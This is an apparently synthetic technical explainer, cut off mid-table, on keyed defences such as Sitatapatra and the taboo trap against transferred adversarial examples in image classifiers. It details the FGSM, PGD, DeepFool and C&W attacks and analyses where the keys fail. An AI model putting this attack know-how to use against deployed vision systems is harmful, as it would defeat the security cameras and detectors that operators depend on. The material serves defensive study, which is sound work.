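# Secret keys that make convolutional networks differ, as a defence against transferred adversarial examples

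## Why does an attack on one network work on another, and what could a key change?

A convolutional neural network, a common kind of image classifier, passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer below. The network ends in one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Training on labelled images sets the weights in the filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. They also found that the altered image, called an adversarial example, often fools other networks, even ones with a different architecture or different training images. This second effect is called transfer. Some defences try to stop it by giving each network a secret key, which is a set of values, chosen per device or per family of devices, that makes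 the network differ internally from others of the same design.

*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao et al., 2019) gives an example of why transfer is a practical worry. A firm sells security cameras to banks and a cheaper range for the home, and both run the same network. An attacker can't experiment on a camera inside a bank vault, but he can buy the home camera, build an adversarial example on it, and then try it on the bank's. The home camera holds the source network, on which he builds the attack, and the bank's camera holds the target network. If the firm copied identical weights into both, an attack that works on one will also work on the other. It is harder to explain why an attack still works when the two networks have different weights.

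### Adversarial examples and four ways to build them

Shumailov and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image x̂ that the network puts in a different class from the original x, although the two differ by no more than a small limit ε:

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The p specifies how to measure the change. For p = ∞, written l∞, the measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. For p = 2 it is the straight-line length of the whole change, and for p = 1 it is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An l1 limit favours attacks that alter a few pixels heavily, while l2 and l∞ attacks alter nearly all pixels a little.

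Papers mix the l∞ and l2 measures, which can give very different numbers for the same change. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 values per image, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Moving every value by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps, gives an l∞ size of 0.02 and an l2 size of 0.02 × √3072, or about 1.1.

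The early papers on keyed networks rely on four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss, which means how fast the error measure used in training rises as each pixel value rises, and moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

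$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

A single step of this kind can do a lot of damage because small changes add up. For example, a weighted sum might have 3,072 inputs and weights of average size 0.05. Moving each input by 0.02 in the worst direction, a change too small to notice, shifts the sum by 0.02 × 0.05 × 3072, or about 3.

FGSM takes little compute, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimates a network's worst-case vulnerability. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps of the same kind. It recomputes the gradient for each step, then pulls the image back inside the limit if the step took it outside. The attacker usually starts from a random point near the original image. According to *Adversarial Robustness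 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD has become the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change that flips a network's answer, as a measure of how robust the network is. The method approximates the boundaries between classes as flat surfaces, steps to the nearest one, and repeats with a new approximation until the class changes. In their experiments, the researchers then lengthened the total change by 2% to make sure that it crossed the boundary. The resulting perturbations were about a fifth the size of those from FGSM.

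Carlini and Wagner set out the fourth attack (C&W below) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It hands the problem to a numerical optimiser, which looks for an image x* that minimises

$$\|x^*-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot G(x^*)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as some wrong class gains on the right one, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by a margin κ, the confidence parameter. With κ = 0, the attack needs only to move the image just over the boundary, much as DeepFool does. A large κ pushes the image well into the wrong class. Neither attack uses a fixed ε, so an experimenter has to measure the size of the perturbation afterwards.

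### Why the gradients of one network work on another

The usual explanation of transfer is a first-order one: treat the target's loss as a straight slope near the image and ask how far a step chosen on the source climbs it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work this out in full. Let ĝ be the gradient of the source's loss at the image and g that of the target's. An attacker with an l2 limit takes a step of length ε along ĝ/‖ĝ‖, the steepest direction on the network he owns. The target's loss then rises by approximately

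$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \cdot \|g\| \cdot \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the source and the target are the same network the cosine is 1, and the attack does all the damage that a step of this length can do. Otherwise the cosine gives the fraction of that damage which carries over.

Suppose the target gives the right class a probability of 0.90. Its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.105. Let ε be 1, which on CIFAR-10 is close to an FGSM step of 0.02, and let the target's gradient have norm 3. A step along that gradient raises the loss to 3.105 and lowers the right class's probability to 4.5%. If the step instead has a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient, the loss rises only to 1.005 and the probability falls to 37%, so another class may well win. At a cosine of 0.1, the right class keeps 67% and the attack fails. Two random directions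 in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, and a step with that cosine would lower the right class's probability by about five percentage points.

So agreement between the gradients that is weak, but still many times what chance would give, is enough for transfer. The attacker also controls ε. If a defence cuts the cosine from 0.3 to 0.1, an attacker who can triple the perturbation restores the attack's original effect.

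FGSM and PGD limit the l∞ norm of the perturbation, so the effect of a step depends on where the two gradients agree in sign rather than on their cosine. If they agree on pixel values that carry 60% of the target's total absolute gradient and disagree on the other 40%, a step achieves 60 − 40 = 20% of what a step using the target's own gradient would have achieved.

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that separately trained networks make the same mistakes because networks trained in the usual way all resemble, to some extent, the linear classifier that the same training data would produce, and that classifier's weights are fairly stable. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by building adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to two shallow models. When the deep network and the shallow model were both wrong, a linear-type classifier picked the same wrong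 digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for a radial-basis-function network, which behaves much less linearly. They say their hypothesis explains a good part of transfer, but not all of it.

Demontis and colleagues tested the alignment account more directly, using various small classifiers that told eights from nines in MNIST. Each target had 5,900 training images, and each surrogate (a model the attacker trains to build attacks) had a different 5,900. The better aligned the gradients of surrogate and target were, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one, and the correlation was statistically significant. This is decent support for the formula, but only on simple models. Their neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, which makes them much simpler than a modern convolutional network.

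The approximation fails when the step is long compared with the distance over which the loss stays close to linear. A network with ReLU activations (which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero) is made of many linear pieces, and the gradient changes from one piece to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many such pieces, more than a random path does, which contradicts the strictly linear explanation given in 2014. Attacks with many steps pose a further problem because they follow the source's loss as its slope changes, not just the slope at the starting point. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) studied when randomly resizing the image during an attack helps the attack transfer. Gradient alignment along the attack's path predicted the effect for individual images,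 but alignment at the unaltered image did not. The formula is best read as an explanation of what transfer depends on, and it won't predict a transfer rate.

### Two networks that differ only in their random start

A network's weights start as random numbers, and two training runs that start from different numbers end with different weights. A vendor who trains each camera's network from new random weights therefore gets different networks without using a key, and a keyed defence has to improve on this baseline. Shumailov and colleagues measured the baseline for LeNet5, a small and old network, on MNIST, and for two networks on CIFAR-10, the efficient MCifarNet, with 1.3 million parameters, and the larger ResNet18. They built adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another of the same design with a different initialisation. Target accuracy is the share of these examples that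 the second network still classified correctly.

| Attack on the source | ResNet18: source accuracy | ResNet18: target accuracy | ResNet18: l2 size | MCifarNet: target accuracy | LeNet5: target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.12% | 93.58% | – | 90.14% | 99.25% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 18.05% | 50.16% | 0.99 | 24.22% | 98.91% |
| DeepFool, 50 iterations | 1.02% | 88.20% | 0.16 | 27.34% | 92.03% |
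| C&W, learning rate 0.5 | 0.55% | 15.00% | 10.02 | 10.47% | 86.56% |
| C&W, same rate, high confidence | 1.09% | 10.39% | 14.63 | 4.69% | 15.78% |

On ResNet18, a different random start prevented almost all of the damage from DeepFool, about half of the damage from FGSM, and almost none from C&W. With ten classes, blind guessing would achieve 10% accuracy.

The perturbations differ too much in size for this to be a fair ranking of the attacks. The C&W perturbation is about sixty times as long as the DeepFool one. Spread evenly over the image, a length of 10 changes every pixel value by 0.18, or about 46 brightness steps out of 255, which anyone would notice. The size probably comes from the learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves in each step. A rate of 0.5 is very high for pixel values that only run from 0 to 1.

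Another experiment separates the effect of the attack method from that of the perturbation's size. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) also attacked pairs of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the random seed, and measured the share of successful adversarial examples that also fooled the second network. DeepFool examples transferred 5.52% of the time, which agrees with the 88.20% accuracy above. C&W examples with κ = 0 had an average l2 size of 0.18, about the same as DeepFool's in the table, and transferred 3.85% of the time. With κ = 30, their average size rose to 0.99 and their transfer rate to 82.91%. So C&W examples transfer about as poorly as DeepFool's when they stop just past the source network's boundary, and much better when they go further.

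This fits the first-order account. An attack that stops at the source's boundary has used the smallest ε that works there, and the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner had seen the same thing in 2016, when their transfer rate rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at κ of about 20. But *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 image classifiers, found that raising κ helped C&W only slightly and that an iterated form of FGSM transferred much better.

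Some entries in the table need care. MCifarNet doesn't fit the explanation by perturbation size, because a DeepFool perturbation with an l2 size of 0.20 left the target with 27.34% accuracy. The LeNet5 figure for FGSM is very weak evidence about transfer, because the attack barely worked on the source network, which still classified 98.20% of those images correctly. The two ResNet18 networks differ by about 2.5 points in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), whereas Ravikumar and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.13 points between seeds, so something besides the random start may have differed in that pair.

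The bigger gap in Shumailov and colleagues' unkeyed baseline is that it leaves out PGD. Ravikumar and colleagues ran PGD with 40 steps and an l∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), and 89.89% of the examples transferred between ResNet18 networks. On CIFAR-10, the rate ranged from 49% to 98% depending on the network design and the training algorithm. They conclude that the initialisation makes no difference to transfer. An earlier experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues hinted at this. They trained twelve MNIST networks from different seeds and had them vote together. An attack built on just one of the networks, with a large ε of 0.25, gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%, close to the 91.1% from an attack built on all twelve.

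Changing the architecture as well does not reliably prevent transfer. Jiang and Chen attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested the adversarial examples on networks of two other designs, with a success rate of 83.9%. Transfer can be even stronger between related designs because, according to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the source and target extract very similar features. For a vendor with one design and one training set, retraining from a new seed therefore stops attacks that barely cross the source network's decision boundary, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those.

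### What a key is for

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Designers of secure systems still follow this principle, and it also applies to cameras. A vendor who ships thousands of devices can't count on the architecture, the training data or the defence itself staying secret, so any protection should rest on something small that differs from device to device. Shumailov and colleagues say they designed Sitatapatra to follow this principle.

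Any claim therefore has to include how much the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights and the key. A grey-box attacker knows everything except the key and any weights produced by training with it. A black-box attacker has only the target's outputs, though Demontis and colleagues, and Jiang and Chen, use the term for an attacker who can't even query the target and has to build his attack on a surrogate. The man with the home camera is a white-box attacker of his own device. Against the bank's camera, he is a grey-box attacker under Kerckhoffs's principle, and he may have no chance to test his attack beforehand.

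A key does not protect a camera the attacker has access to. Shumailov and colleagues say that he can observe the device's inputs and outputs and construct adversarial examples by standard optimisation. They claim that those examples will not work on a device with a different key, so the protection covers only devices with other keys. If every home camera shares one key, an attacker who buys one can defeat them all, while the bank's camera stays safe as long as its own key stays secret. An attacker who extracts the bank's key and weights has white-box access again.

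A key also differs from defences that rely on fresh randomness. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense*, redraw some of the network's parameters every time it processes an image, so that an attack built on one draw may fail on the next. Their method tries to protect the same device that the attack was built on. A keyed network, by contrast, stays the same from one image to the next, and its owner can compute its exact gradients.

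In the formula, the attacker chooses ε. The norm of the target's gradient measures how fragile the target is against any attacker, and a defence that shrinks it would also help the captured device. That leaves the cosine for a key to change between devices. A secret random seed is already a kind of key, but according to the evidence above it changes the cosine too little. A better key must make the gradients of two networks differ more in direction while both networks still classify the same images correctly. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right that shared training data pulls networks towards the same linear classifier, there is a limit to how much the gradients can differ. Carlini and Wagner add that any defence must also block transfer from unprotected networks, or the attacker will build his examples on one of those.

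The other way to use a key is to let the attack reach the network and detect it there. If each network keeps its internal values within a range that only the key's holder knows, an image built to attack another network may push those values outside the range. Sitatapatra combines the two approaches, with a guard module that is meant to scatter the gradients and a detector module that raises an alarm.

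## How is a key built into the activations of a convolutional network?

Sitatapatra's detector develops an idea that four of its six authors first published in 2018. In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) retrain a network so that certain activations hardly ever occur on ordinary images. If one of these taboo activations occurs in use, the device treats the image as adversarial. An activation here is a single number in the output of a convolutional layer after the ReLU, so it is zero or positive. Each filter in the layer produces one channel of this output, which is a grid of activations that record how strongly the filter responded at each position in the image.

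The scheme relies on the hypothesis, stated by Shumailov and colleagues in the later Sitatapatra paper, that an attacker who moves an image along a gradient is likely to drive some activations far above their usual level. If training has kept the activations of clean images within a narrow range, these high activations will be easy to detect.

### Setting a taboo trap

The designer starts with a normally trained network, runs all N training images through it, and records the largest activation in each layer for each image. A percentile of those maxima becomes the layer's threshold:

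$$\alpha_l = \mathrm{Percentile}_n\big(\max(A_{1,l}),\,\dots,\,\max(A_{N,l})\big)$$

Here A with the subscripts i and l stands for all the activations of layer l on image i. A lower percentile requires a larger change to the network. Suppose that the maxima in one layer run from 3 to 9, with 99% of them below 8 and 1% below 3.5. If the threshold is the 99th percentile, which is 8, retraining only has to lower the maximum for one image in a hundred. If it is the 1st percentile, which is 3.5, retraining has to lower the maximum for almost every image. One published experiment uses a threshold described as the "maximum 1st percentile". Taken literally, this means the lower threshold, although the phrase could also mean the top 1%.

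The designer then retrains the network with an added penalty:

$$L = L_{SGD} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{B} f_t(A_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, weighted by λ, runs over the B images in a training batch. The paper's transform function, f_t, counts the activations that reach or exceed their layer's threshold.

The penalty presumably acted on the size of the over-excited activations, since the paper's text describes the training as reducing their values. A literal count of them would not work, because gradient descent changes each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would alter the loss, and a tiny change almost never alters a count. The researchers found that starting from an already trained network could lead to a poor compromise between the classification loss and the penalty, and they adjusted the training settings to balance the two.

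Once the network is in use, the device compares every activation with its layer's threshold and raises an alarm if any activation exceeds it. The comparison takes almost no computation, which matters because the trap is meant for cheap, battery-powered hardware.

### What the trap catches on the network under attack

Shumailov and colleagues tested the trap on LeNet5, MCifarNet and ResNet18, the same designs they later used for Sitatapatra. They built the adversarial examples on the protected network itself, so these results concern detection rather than transfer. The attacks came from a public software library and were designed only to change the class, with no attempt to avoid the alarm.

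The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the attacker's overall success rate, which is the share of images that fooled the network multiplied by the share of those that set off no alarm.

| Attack on ResNet18 | Still classified correctly | Alarms among images that fooled the network | Fooled the network without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 60% | 1% | 40% |
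| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 35% | 16% | 55% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 8% | 91% | 8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 6% | 92% | 8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.07 | 1% | 94% | 6% |
| DeepFool, 1 step | 71% | 2% | 28% |
| DeepFool, 3 steps | 40% | 3% | 58% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 26% | 5% | 70% |

The 91% detection rate for FGSM at ε = 0.08 overstates the protection, because the attacker picks ε. If he halves it to 0.04, the network makes fewer mistakes, but the detector misses most of them, and his success rate rises from 8% to 55%. DeepFool succeeds even more often, because its changes are so small that they rarely push any activation over the threshold.

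After five steps of DeepFool, the alarm caught only 5% of the images that fooled ResNet18, but it went off for 71% of the images that the network still classified correctly. Perhaps those images were hard to push over a boundary, so DeepFool had already changed them a good deal. A vendor could still use these alarms to learn that somebody is attacking his cameras, but they do little to stop the attacks that work.

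I am wary of the PGD results. The detection rate on ResNet18 was 94% at ε = 0.07 and also at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.0, where an attacker could replace the image altogether.

The paper's text mentions PGD "with binary search", so the software probably chose the size of the perturbation itself and ignored the setting. The false-alarm rate is also slightly unclear, because the researchers say they kept it under 1% on clean images, but their table lists 2% for clean images that the network classified correctly.

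Detection was worse on the smaller networks. On MCifarNet, FGSM at ε = 0.02 fooled the network on 96% of the images, and the alarm detected only 4% of those. Even at ε = 0.1, it detected only 64%. The researchers suggest that detection depends on how much spare capacity a network has for its task. This is plausible, since a network with little spare capacity can't easily function with part of its range removed.

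They also compared the trap with two heavier detection schemes, MagNet and SafetyNet, on LeNet5. Against FGSM, the trap caught 99%, MagNet 100%, and two versions of SafetyNet 92% and 98%. That test used ε = 0.8, which lets each pixel change by up to four fifths of the brightness range, so it is very weak evidence about subtle attacks. Against DeepFool, the trap caught 14%, MagNet 100%, and the two versions of SafetyNet 82% and 92%. The researchers accept this weakness because they designed the trap to stop low-compute attacks at scale, and they don't count DeepFool as one.

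### Different taboos as different keys

A percentile threshold is a weak secret, because a grey-box attacker who has the training images and the design could train a similar network, profile it the same way and get similar thresholds. To turn the taboo into a key, the designer must make a choice the attacker can't reconstruct. Shumailov and colleagues propose applying the percentile rule to a random subset of the activations, or combining several transform functions that cover different activations and ranges.

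The three transform functions tested on LeNet5 restricted activations to different ranges. The first kept each layer's activations between 0 and a threshold profiled for that layer. The second kept the first layer's activations between 0 and 1 and did not restrict the other layers. The third allowed three separate ranges in every layer, from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, so a value of 1.5 would set off the alarm but 2.5 would not. All three networks had a clean accuracy of about 99% and a false-alarm rate under 1%.

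| Detection rate on LeNet5 | Profiled threshold, all layers | 0 to 1, first layer only | Three ranges, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| PGD, ε = 0.07, 5 steps | 94% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 1% | 12% | 6% |

The researchers conclude that each attack exploits a particular layer within a particular range, and that a defender can choose transform functions to suit the expected attacks. The evidence is weak. In their main experiment, a percentile threshold on LeNet5 caught 63% of the PGD examples and 14% of the DeepFool ones, compared with 94% and 1% in this one. The two experiments may differ in the percentiles used or in how detections were counted. But if results for one type of taboo can vary this much, testing a single network per type isn't enough to show that the types themselves differ.

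### What the certified version guarantees

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) gave the idea a formal guarantee in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* and called the result the Certifiable Taboo Trap. A guarantee for an alarm can mean either that every adversarial example up to a stated size sets off the alarm, or that every image that sets off the alarm is adversarial. A bank would probably prefer the first, because it rules out missed attacks, while the second only rules out false alarms.

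According to its abstract, *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* guarantees detection for certain l∞ sizes, under an assumption that the researchers consider reasonable. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that the scheme can still miss attacks. In their reading, it certifies that the images it flags are adversarial.

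The detection rates they list for the scheme support their reading, at least at the attack sizes they cover. On CIFAR-10, the looser of two variants detected 24.3% of PGD attacks of size 0.01, and the stricter one detected 16.6%. At size 0.02, the rates were 70.3% and 49.9%. Both variants detected about 96% of FGSM examples of size 0.02.

The same table lists false-alarm rates of 6.4% and 3.0% on CIFAR-10, so a flagged image is not certain to be adversarial either. Guaranteeing that it is would require an assumption about the clean images the device will receive. Training can keep the activations of the training images inside the permitted range, but those of a new clean image may still fall outside it.

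Zhang and colleagues also show that guaranteeing no attack gets through causes many false alarms. They use a network whose class scores can't change faster than a known rate L as the image changes. An attacker who changes an image by at most ε in l2 length can then move it only a limited distance past a class boundary. If the device rejects every image whose top class leads the runner-up by less than √2·L·ε, it rejects every successful adversarial example of that size, even when the attacker knows everything. It also rejects many clean images, because they lie near a boundary too. On CIFAR-10, with a network for which L is 1, the false-alarm rate was 10.5% at ε = 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. An ordinary FGSM step of 0.02 has an l2 length of about 1, so a guarantee against attacks of that size would make the camera almost useless. The taboo trap has far fewer false alarms, but it lets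 attacks through.

### The polynomial in Sitatapatra's detector

Sitatapatra replaces the profiled threshold with a formula that comes from the key. For each activation x, the detector computes a polynomial:

$$f(x) = a_n x^n + a_{n-1}x^{n-1} + \dots + a_0$$

and compares the result with a threshold t, which must be positive. The key consists of the degree n, the coefficients and t. Shumailov and colleagues used second-order polynomials (n = 2) throughout their evaluation. The criterion is

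$$g(x) = f(x)\cdot\big(\mathrm{sign}(f(x)-t)\big)_+$$

where the plus sign stands for the ReLU. If f(x) is above t, the sign is 1 and g(x) equals f(x). If f(x) is below t, the sign is −1, the ReLU turns it into 0, and g(x) is 0. Training adds up g over all the activations in all the layers and includes the sum in the loss:

$$R = \sum_{l} \|g(x_l)\|_1$$

If the key is 2x² + 3x + 5 with threshold 6, an activation of 0.2 gives 5.68, which is below the threshold, so it adds nothing to the training penalty and sets off no alarm in use. An activation of 0.5 gives 7, which adds 7 to the penalty in training and sets off the alarm in use. Because g uses the value of the polynomial instead of counting violations, it has a slope that gradient descent can follow back towards the permitted range. The training needs only clean images.

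A single activation outside its range raises an alarm, so this must happen very rarely on clean images. A second-order key takes three operations per activation, and the researchers count 152,094 operations for the detector in ResNet18, so it checks about 50,700 activations per image. They tuned each network to a false-alarm rate below 1%. If violations were independent, staying below that rate would mean each activation could leave its range only about once in five million clean images. In practice violations probably cluster in unusual images, which makes the target easier to meet.

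### Which activations the published keys permit

Shumailov and colleagues name four keys but do not say which activations each one permits. The ranges follow from their formulas, and the calculation here is not theirs. The edge of a range lies where f(x) equals t. For the key above, that means

$$2x^2+3x-1=0, \qquad x=\frac{-3\pm\sqrt{17}}{4}$$

which gives −1.781 and 0.281. The polynomial is below the threshold between those two values. An activation after the ReLU can't be negative, so the permitted range runs from 0 to 0.281. The other keys work the same way.

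| Polynomial | Threshold | Where f(x) = t | Permitted activations | Slope of f at the upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x² + 3x + 5 | 6 | −1.781 and 0.281 | 0 to 0.281 | 4.1 |
| 2x² + 4x + 5 | 6 | −2.225 and 0.225 | 0 to 0.225 | 4.9 |
| 0.1x² − x + 2 | 3 | −0.916 and 10.92 | 0 to 10.92 | 1.2 |
| x² − 22x + 120 | 10 | 7.68 and 14.32 | 7.68 to 14.32 | 6.6 |

Each of these keys triggers the alarm according to whether an activation lies inside a single interval. A second-order polynomial equals a given threshold at no more than two points, and if its leading coefficient is positive, it is below the threshold only between them. With a negative leading coefficient, the key would forbid the interval between the two points and permit the rest. Two numbers therefore describe the alarm completely, although the key contains four. For example, the key 2x² + 3x + 5 with threshold 6 triggers the alarm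 on exactly the same activations as a rule that no activation may exceed 0.281. Three of the four keys are upper limits of this kind, much like the taboo trap's thresholds except that every layer has the same limit.

The coefficients still matter during training, because they set how steeply the penalty rises. The last column of the table shows the slope at the upper edge of each range. Under the first key, the slope is 4.1 just above 0.281, whereas under the third it is only 1.2 just above 10.92. Two keys with the same interval but different slopes could therefore produce different weights in training, although their alarms would follow the same rule.

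Higher degrees allow more intervals. The three ranges that the taboo trap used, 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, correspond to a fifth-order key:

$$x^5-15x^4+85x^3-225x^2+274x \quad\text{with threshold } 120$$

Subtracting the threshold leaves (x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4)(x−5), which changes sign at each whole number from 1 to 5. So the general formula can express more complex taboos than the published keys do.

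### Upper limits that a network can satisfy by rescaling

In Sitatapatra's main experiments, the source and the target had keys with the limits 0.281 and 10.92. A network can move from one limit to the other without changing what it does, even though the two numbers are far apart. This argument also goes beyond the paper.

If the input to a ReLU layer becomes 38.9 times as large, so does its output. Rescaling can therefore make a network that keeps its activations between 0 and 0.281 satisfy the limit of 10.92. It multiplies the weights and biases of the first layer by 38.9, but only the biases of the layers between the first and the last. In the final layer, it divides the weights by 38.9 and leaves the biases alone. Every activation is then 38.9 times as large, and the class scores are unchanged. The new network gives the same answers as the old one and its alarm goes off on the same images,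 so any adversarial example that fools one without setting off its alarm does the same to the other. The guard described below doesn't prevent this, because dividing its trained matrix by 38.9 cancels the change in scale.

The two limits therefore do not force the networks to differ. Training may still produce different networks, because it starts from weights of ordinary size. Activations then typically have a size of around 1, so a limit of 0.281 restricts them heavily from the start, while a limit of 10.92 hardly restricts them. That would fit the findings of Shumailov and colleagues that a narrower permitted range made the network harder to train and that strong restrictions improved detection. They explain that gradient descent struggles to converge when the constraint is too strict. By the rescaling argument, a low limit is no harder to satisfy in principle than a high one, so the difficulty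 must come from the starting weights and the training settings.

The fourth key is different because its range, 7.68 to 14.32, excludes zero. Rescaling can't turn a range that starts at 0 into this one. ReLUs in an ordinary network often output zero, but if a network satisfied the fourth key completely, none would do so on a clean image. Each would pass its input on unchanged, and the convolutional layers would lose the non-linearity that the ReLU normally supplies. Only other parts of the network, such as the guard and any max pooling, could make up for that loss.

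It is also hard to see how training would satisfy this key. The penalty falls steeply as an activation rises from zero, but a ReLU with a negative input passes no gradient back to the weights. The penalty could raise such an activation only indirectly, through other positions or images where the same filter gives a positive response. The researchers did train networks with this key for an experiment on tracing adversarial examples to their source, but their paper does not explain how this worked despite the ban on zero. Perhaps the detector read some values before the ReLU, or the networks learned to work without it.

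### How the guard rescales the channels

The guard sits after the convolutional layer and its detector, and changes what the next layer receives. Shumailov and colleagues took the idea from earlier networks that amplify useful channels and suppress the rest, depending on the image. They added constants that come from the key:

$$h(x_l) = x_l\cdot\big(\gamma_l\cdot \mathrm{pool}(x_l)\,\phi_l\big)$$

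The pooling step averages each channel over all its positions, which leaves one number per channel. The guard multiplies this list of averages by a learned matrix φ. It then multiplies each channel's result by that channel's constant in γ, and uses the product to scale every activation in the channel. The constants are random numbers between 0 and 1, generated with the key as the seed. They stay fixed throughout training and use.

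A layer with two channels is enough to show the steps. Let the channel averages be 2 and 1, and let

$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \gamma=(0.5,\;0.2)$$

The matrix turns the averages into 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 for the first channel and 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.0 for the second. Multiplying these by γ gives factors of 0.6 and 0.2. The guard multiplies every activation in the first channel by 0.6 and every activation in the second by 0.2. A different image would have different averages and so different factors.

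The researchers intend the different constants in different devices to diversify the gradients and force the networks into different local minima, where training can settle. The formula does not guarantee that the networks will reach different minima.

### Why training can cancel the guard's constants

Suppose a second device has the constants 0.9 and 0.4. If training divides the first column of its matrix by 3 and the second by 2, the averages 2 and 1 become 0.667 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the new constants gives 0.6 and 0.2 again. The two guards then behave identically on every image.

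The general case takes one line, which again does not come from the paper. Write p for the list of channel averages. The factor for channel j is

$$\gamma_j\sum_i p_i\,\phi_{ij}=\sum_i p_i\,\psi_{ij},\qquad \psi_{ij}=\phi_{ij}\,\gamma_j$$

Only the combined matrix ψ affects what the guard does. As long as no constant is zero, the network can produce any ψ by setting each entry of φ to the corresponding entry of ψ divided by γ. Every such key therefore gives the network the same set of possible functions. A constant of zero would permanently switch off its channel, but a random number between 0 and 1 is practically never zero.

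Two networks with different keys could thus learn the same function, and every adversarial example would then transfer between them. Training is very unlikely to produce exactly the same function twice, but that is also true of networks that differ only in their random seed.

The key does change the course of training. The starting value of ψ is the starting value of φ multiplied by γ, so a small constant makes the channel start out weaker. It also makes the channel's factors learn more slowly. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, the gradient for φ contains one factor of γ, and converting the change in φ into a change in ψ brings in another:

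$$\Delta\psi_{ij}=-\eta\,\gamma_j^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\psi_{ij}}$$

The entries of ψ for a channel whose constant is 0.9 therefore change 81 times as fast during training as those for a channel whose constant is 0.1, given the same slope. With an optimiser such as Adam, which evens out the size of its steps, the ratio falls to about 9. A penalty on large weights, which many training recipes include, would add a lasting bias, because a channel with a small constant needs larger entries in φ to have the same effect. Some functions would then incur a larger penalty under one key than under another, though none would be ruled out.

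The guard's key therefore resembles a second random seed. An ordinary seed also changes where training starts without changing what the network can represent, and networks that differ only in their seeds remain vulnerable to PGD attacks made on one another. Unlike an ordinary seed, the guard also makes channels learn at different speeds. It would do better than a new seed only if those differences led training to a network with quite different gradients.

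## Do networks with different activation keys resist each other's attacks?

Sitatapatra's formulas don't guarantee that two networks with different keys will differ, but training may still make them differ in practice, which only an experiment can show. Shumailov and colleagues trained such pairs of LeNet5, MCifarNet and ResNet18 networks. They generated adversarial examples on one network in each pair, the source, then measured how many the other, the target, still classified correctly and how many its detector flagged.

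The source had the strict key, with a limit of 0.281, and the target had the loose one, with a limit of 10.92. The researchers say they tried many keys during development and reported the worst performance. A loose limit on the target is consistent with this, since stricter keys improved detection. A bank's camera with the stricter key might raise more alarms than the figures below suggest, but the main experiment didn't test a strict target against a loose source.

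The next table compares these results with the unkeyed baseline, in which the two networks differed only in their random initialisation. The l2 sizes are averages over the perturbed images.

| Network | Attack on the source | Target accuracy, unkeyed | Target accuracy, keyed | l2 size, unkeyed / keyed | Detection rate, keyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 98.91% | 98.44% | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.00% |
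| | PGD, 50 steps | not tested | 98.44% | – / 1.96 | 0.00% |
| | DeepFool, 50 iterations | 92.03% | 98.91% | 1.86 / 1.51 | 0.00% |
| | C&W, learning rate 0.5 | 86.56% | 93.98% | 3.09 / 2.95 | 2.35% |
| | C&W, same rate, high confidence | 15.78% | 29.92% | 5.12 / 5.22 | 16.02% |
| MCifarNet | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 24.22% | 38.64% | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.85% |
| | PGD, 50 steps | not tested | 41.90% | – / 0.76 | 1.84% |
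| | DeepFool, 50 iterations | 27.34% | 76.25% | 0.20 / 0.38 | 1.30% |
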